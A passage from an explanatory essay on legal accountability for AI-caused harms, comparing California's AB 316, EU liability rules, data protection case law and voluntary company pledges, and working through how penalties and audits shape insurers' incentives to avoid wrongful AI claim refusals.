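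| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Defendants who made, modified or used an AI can't argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously | Yes, in any civil case where a defendant tries the argument |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No. It is voluntary |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company | Only through whatever contracts the companies sign |

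The AI Act and the product liability directive would do little for the refused family, even in an EU country. The AI Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an unpaid claim. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. The family's best option is to complain or sue under the policy, much as Moffatt relied on the ordinary law of negligence.

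Data protection law could help people affected by an AI's decision obtain a proper review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insurer whose reviewer approves nearly every decision an AI makes might therefore struggle to argue that a human made the decision.

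The product liability directive is much more useful to someone injured by a driverless car. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and if the maker withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. But in most circumstances a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, but where they keep it, the victim of an unforeseeable failure could face the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described.

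California's AB 316 would block the argument that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but a defendant can still dispute that its AI caused the harm. SB 53 might not have led to the Medicare breach being reported sooner, because it defines critical incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

The voluntary promises may still change what companies do. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research gives an outside group access that no customer could demand, but it lasts four months, and neither policyholders nor governments are parties to it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. If parliament required this by law, a company couldn't end the arrangement because the findings were awkward.

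### Redress, incentives and learning

Accountability most obviously provides redress, though usually only for people who ask. Moffatt first applied for the money in November 2022 and won the case in February 2024. Many customers would have given up, since only a few hundred dollars were at stake.

An insurer has less incentive to avoid errors when few customers appeal and those who win receive only what they were owed. Suppose it wrongly refuses claims of £10,000 and one in five customers appeals successfully. On average, it pays £2,000 per wrongful refusal and keeps £8,000. To remove that gain, it would have to pay £50,000 on every successful appeal. If random audits raised the share of errors found to four in five, £12,500 for each would be enough. Finding more errors therefore removes the gain without a very large penalty, and more of the wronged customers get their money.

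Accountability can also help organisations learn. Air Canada noted the chatbot's mistake in order to correct it, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after the breaches. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that a public process also teaches others in a similar position what people expect of them. A confidential settlement would not teach other insurers this. Cranefield and Oren also mention research by James March and Johan Olsen suggesting that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change. A claims manager who feared blame for every AI error might keep using human assessors who make more errors than the AI.

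Liability may make an insurer more careful across thousands of claims, but a customer can't tell from it whether the refusal of her own claim is right. She still needs a reason she can check and someone who will review the decision.

Some harms can't be put right. Compensation can go to Elaine Herzberg's relatives but not to her, and no fine can make leaked medical records private again. Liability is also a weaker incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing £10 billion of damage, preventing that is worth up to £10 million to society. A company with £50 million in assets stands to lose only £50,000 on average, so liability gives it little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but for harms on this scale DeBardeleben is right that the controls have to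 be in place before the system acts.
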